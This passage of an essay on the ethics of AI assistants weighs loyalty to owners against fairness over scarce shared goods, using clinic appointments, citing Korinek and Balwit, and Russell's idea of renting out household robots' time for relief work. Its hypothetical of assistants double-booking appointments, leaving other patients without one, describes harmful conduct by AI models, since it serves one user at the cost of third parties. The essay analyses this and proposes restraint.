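Ana may give Ben a dose that she owns, but the clinic must be impartial with a dose that belongs to the public. Many choices are harder to classify. Suppose the clinic has 100 appointments a week and 80 patients who need one. If 40 of their assistants each book a second appointment in case the first is inconvenient, there are 120 requests, and 20 fail. Some of those may come from patients who have no appointment at all. Each extra booking would be harmless on its own, and a busy human secretary might have done the same for one or two employers.

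Korinek and Balwit distinguish violations of existing norms from harms that those norms don't cover, and double booking may be one of those harms. The clinic could prevent it by allowing only one booking per patient, but the same problem can arise wherever people share something scarce, such as restaurant tables or school places, and nobody can list every case in advance. A reasonable default would be for an assistant to consider what would happen if every other assistant did the same, and to hold back if its own user would object to the result. This would stop the double bookings, but it wouldn't settle a dispute in which the user would happily accept the result, as someone with a very good assistant might.

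People also disagree about how large the group behind the shared rules should be. The clinic's system is impartial between Ben and Carl only because both live in town. If a patient in the next town would gain 30 from the dose, a system that served both towns would give it to that patient. From the next town's point of view, the clinic's system favors its own residents, much as a loyal assistant favors its owner. Korinek and Balwit note that larger groups usually agree on less, so rules that covered everyone in the world would probably settle fewer questions than a town's.

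That leaves the people in Somalia without a system that serves them, since household robots would favour their owners and clinics would favour their own districts. Russell's idea of paying owners for their robots' time is one way to help without each robot having to decide for itself when to leave home. If a million households each sold an hour a day, a relief agency could send a million hours of work a day wherever it was most needed, and each robot could still serve its owner the rest of the time.
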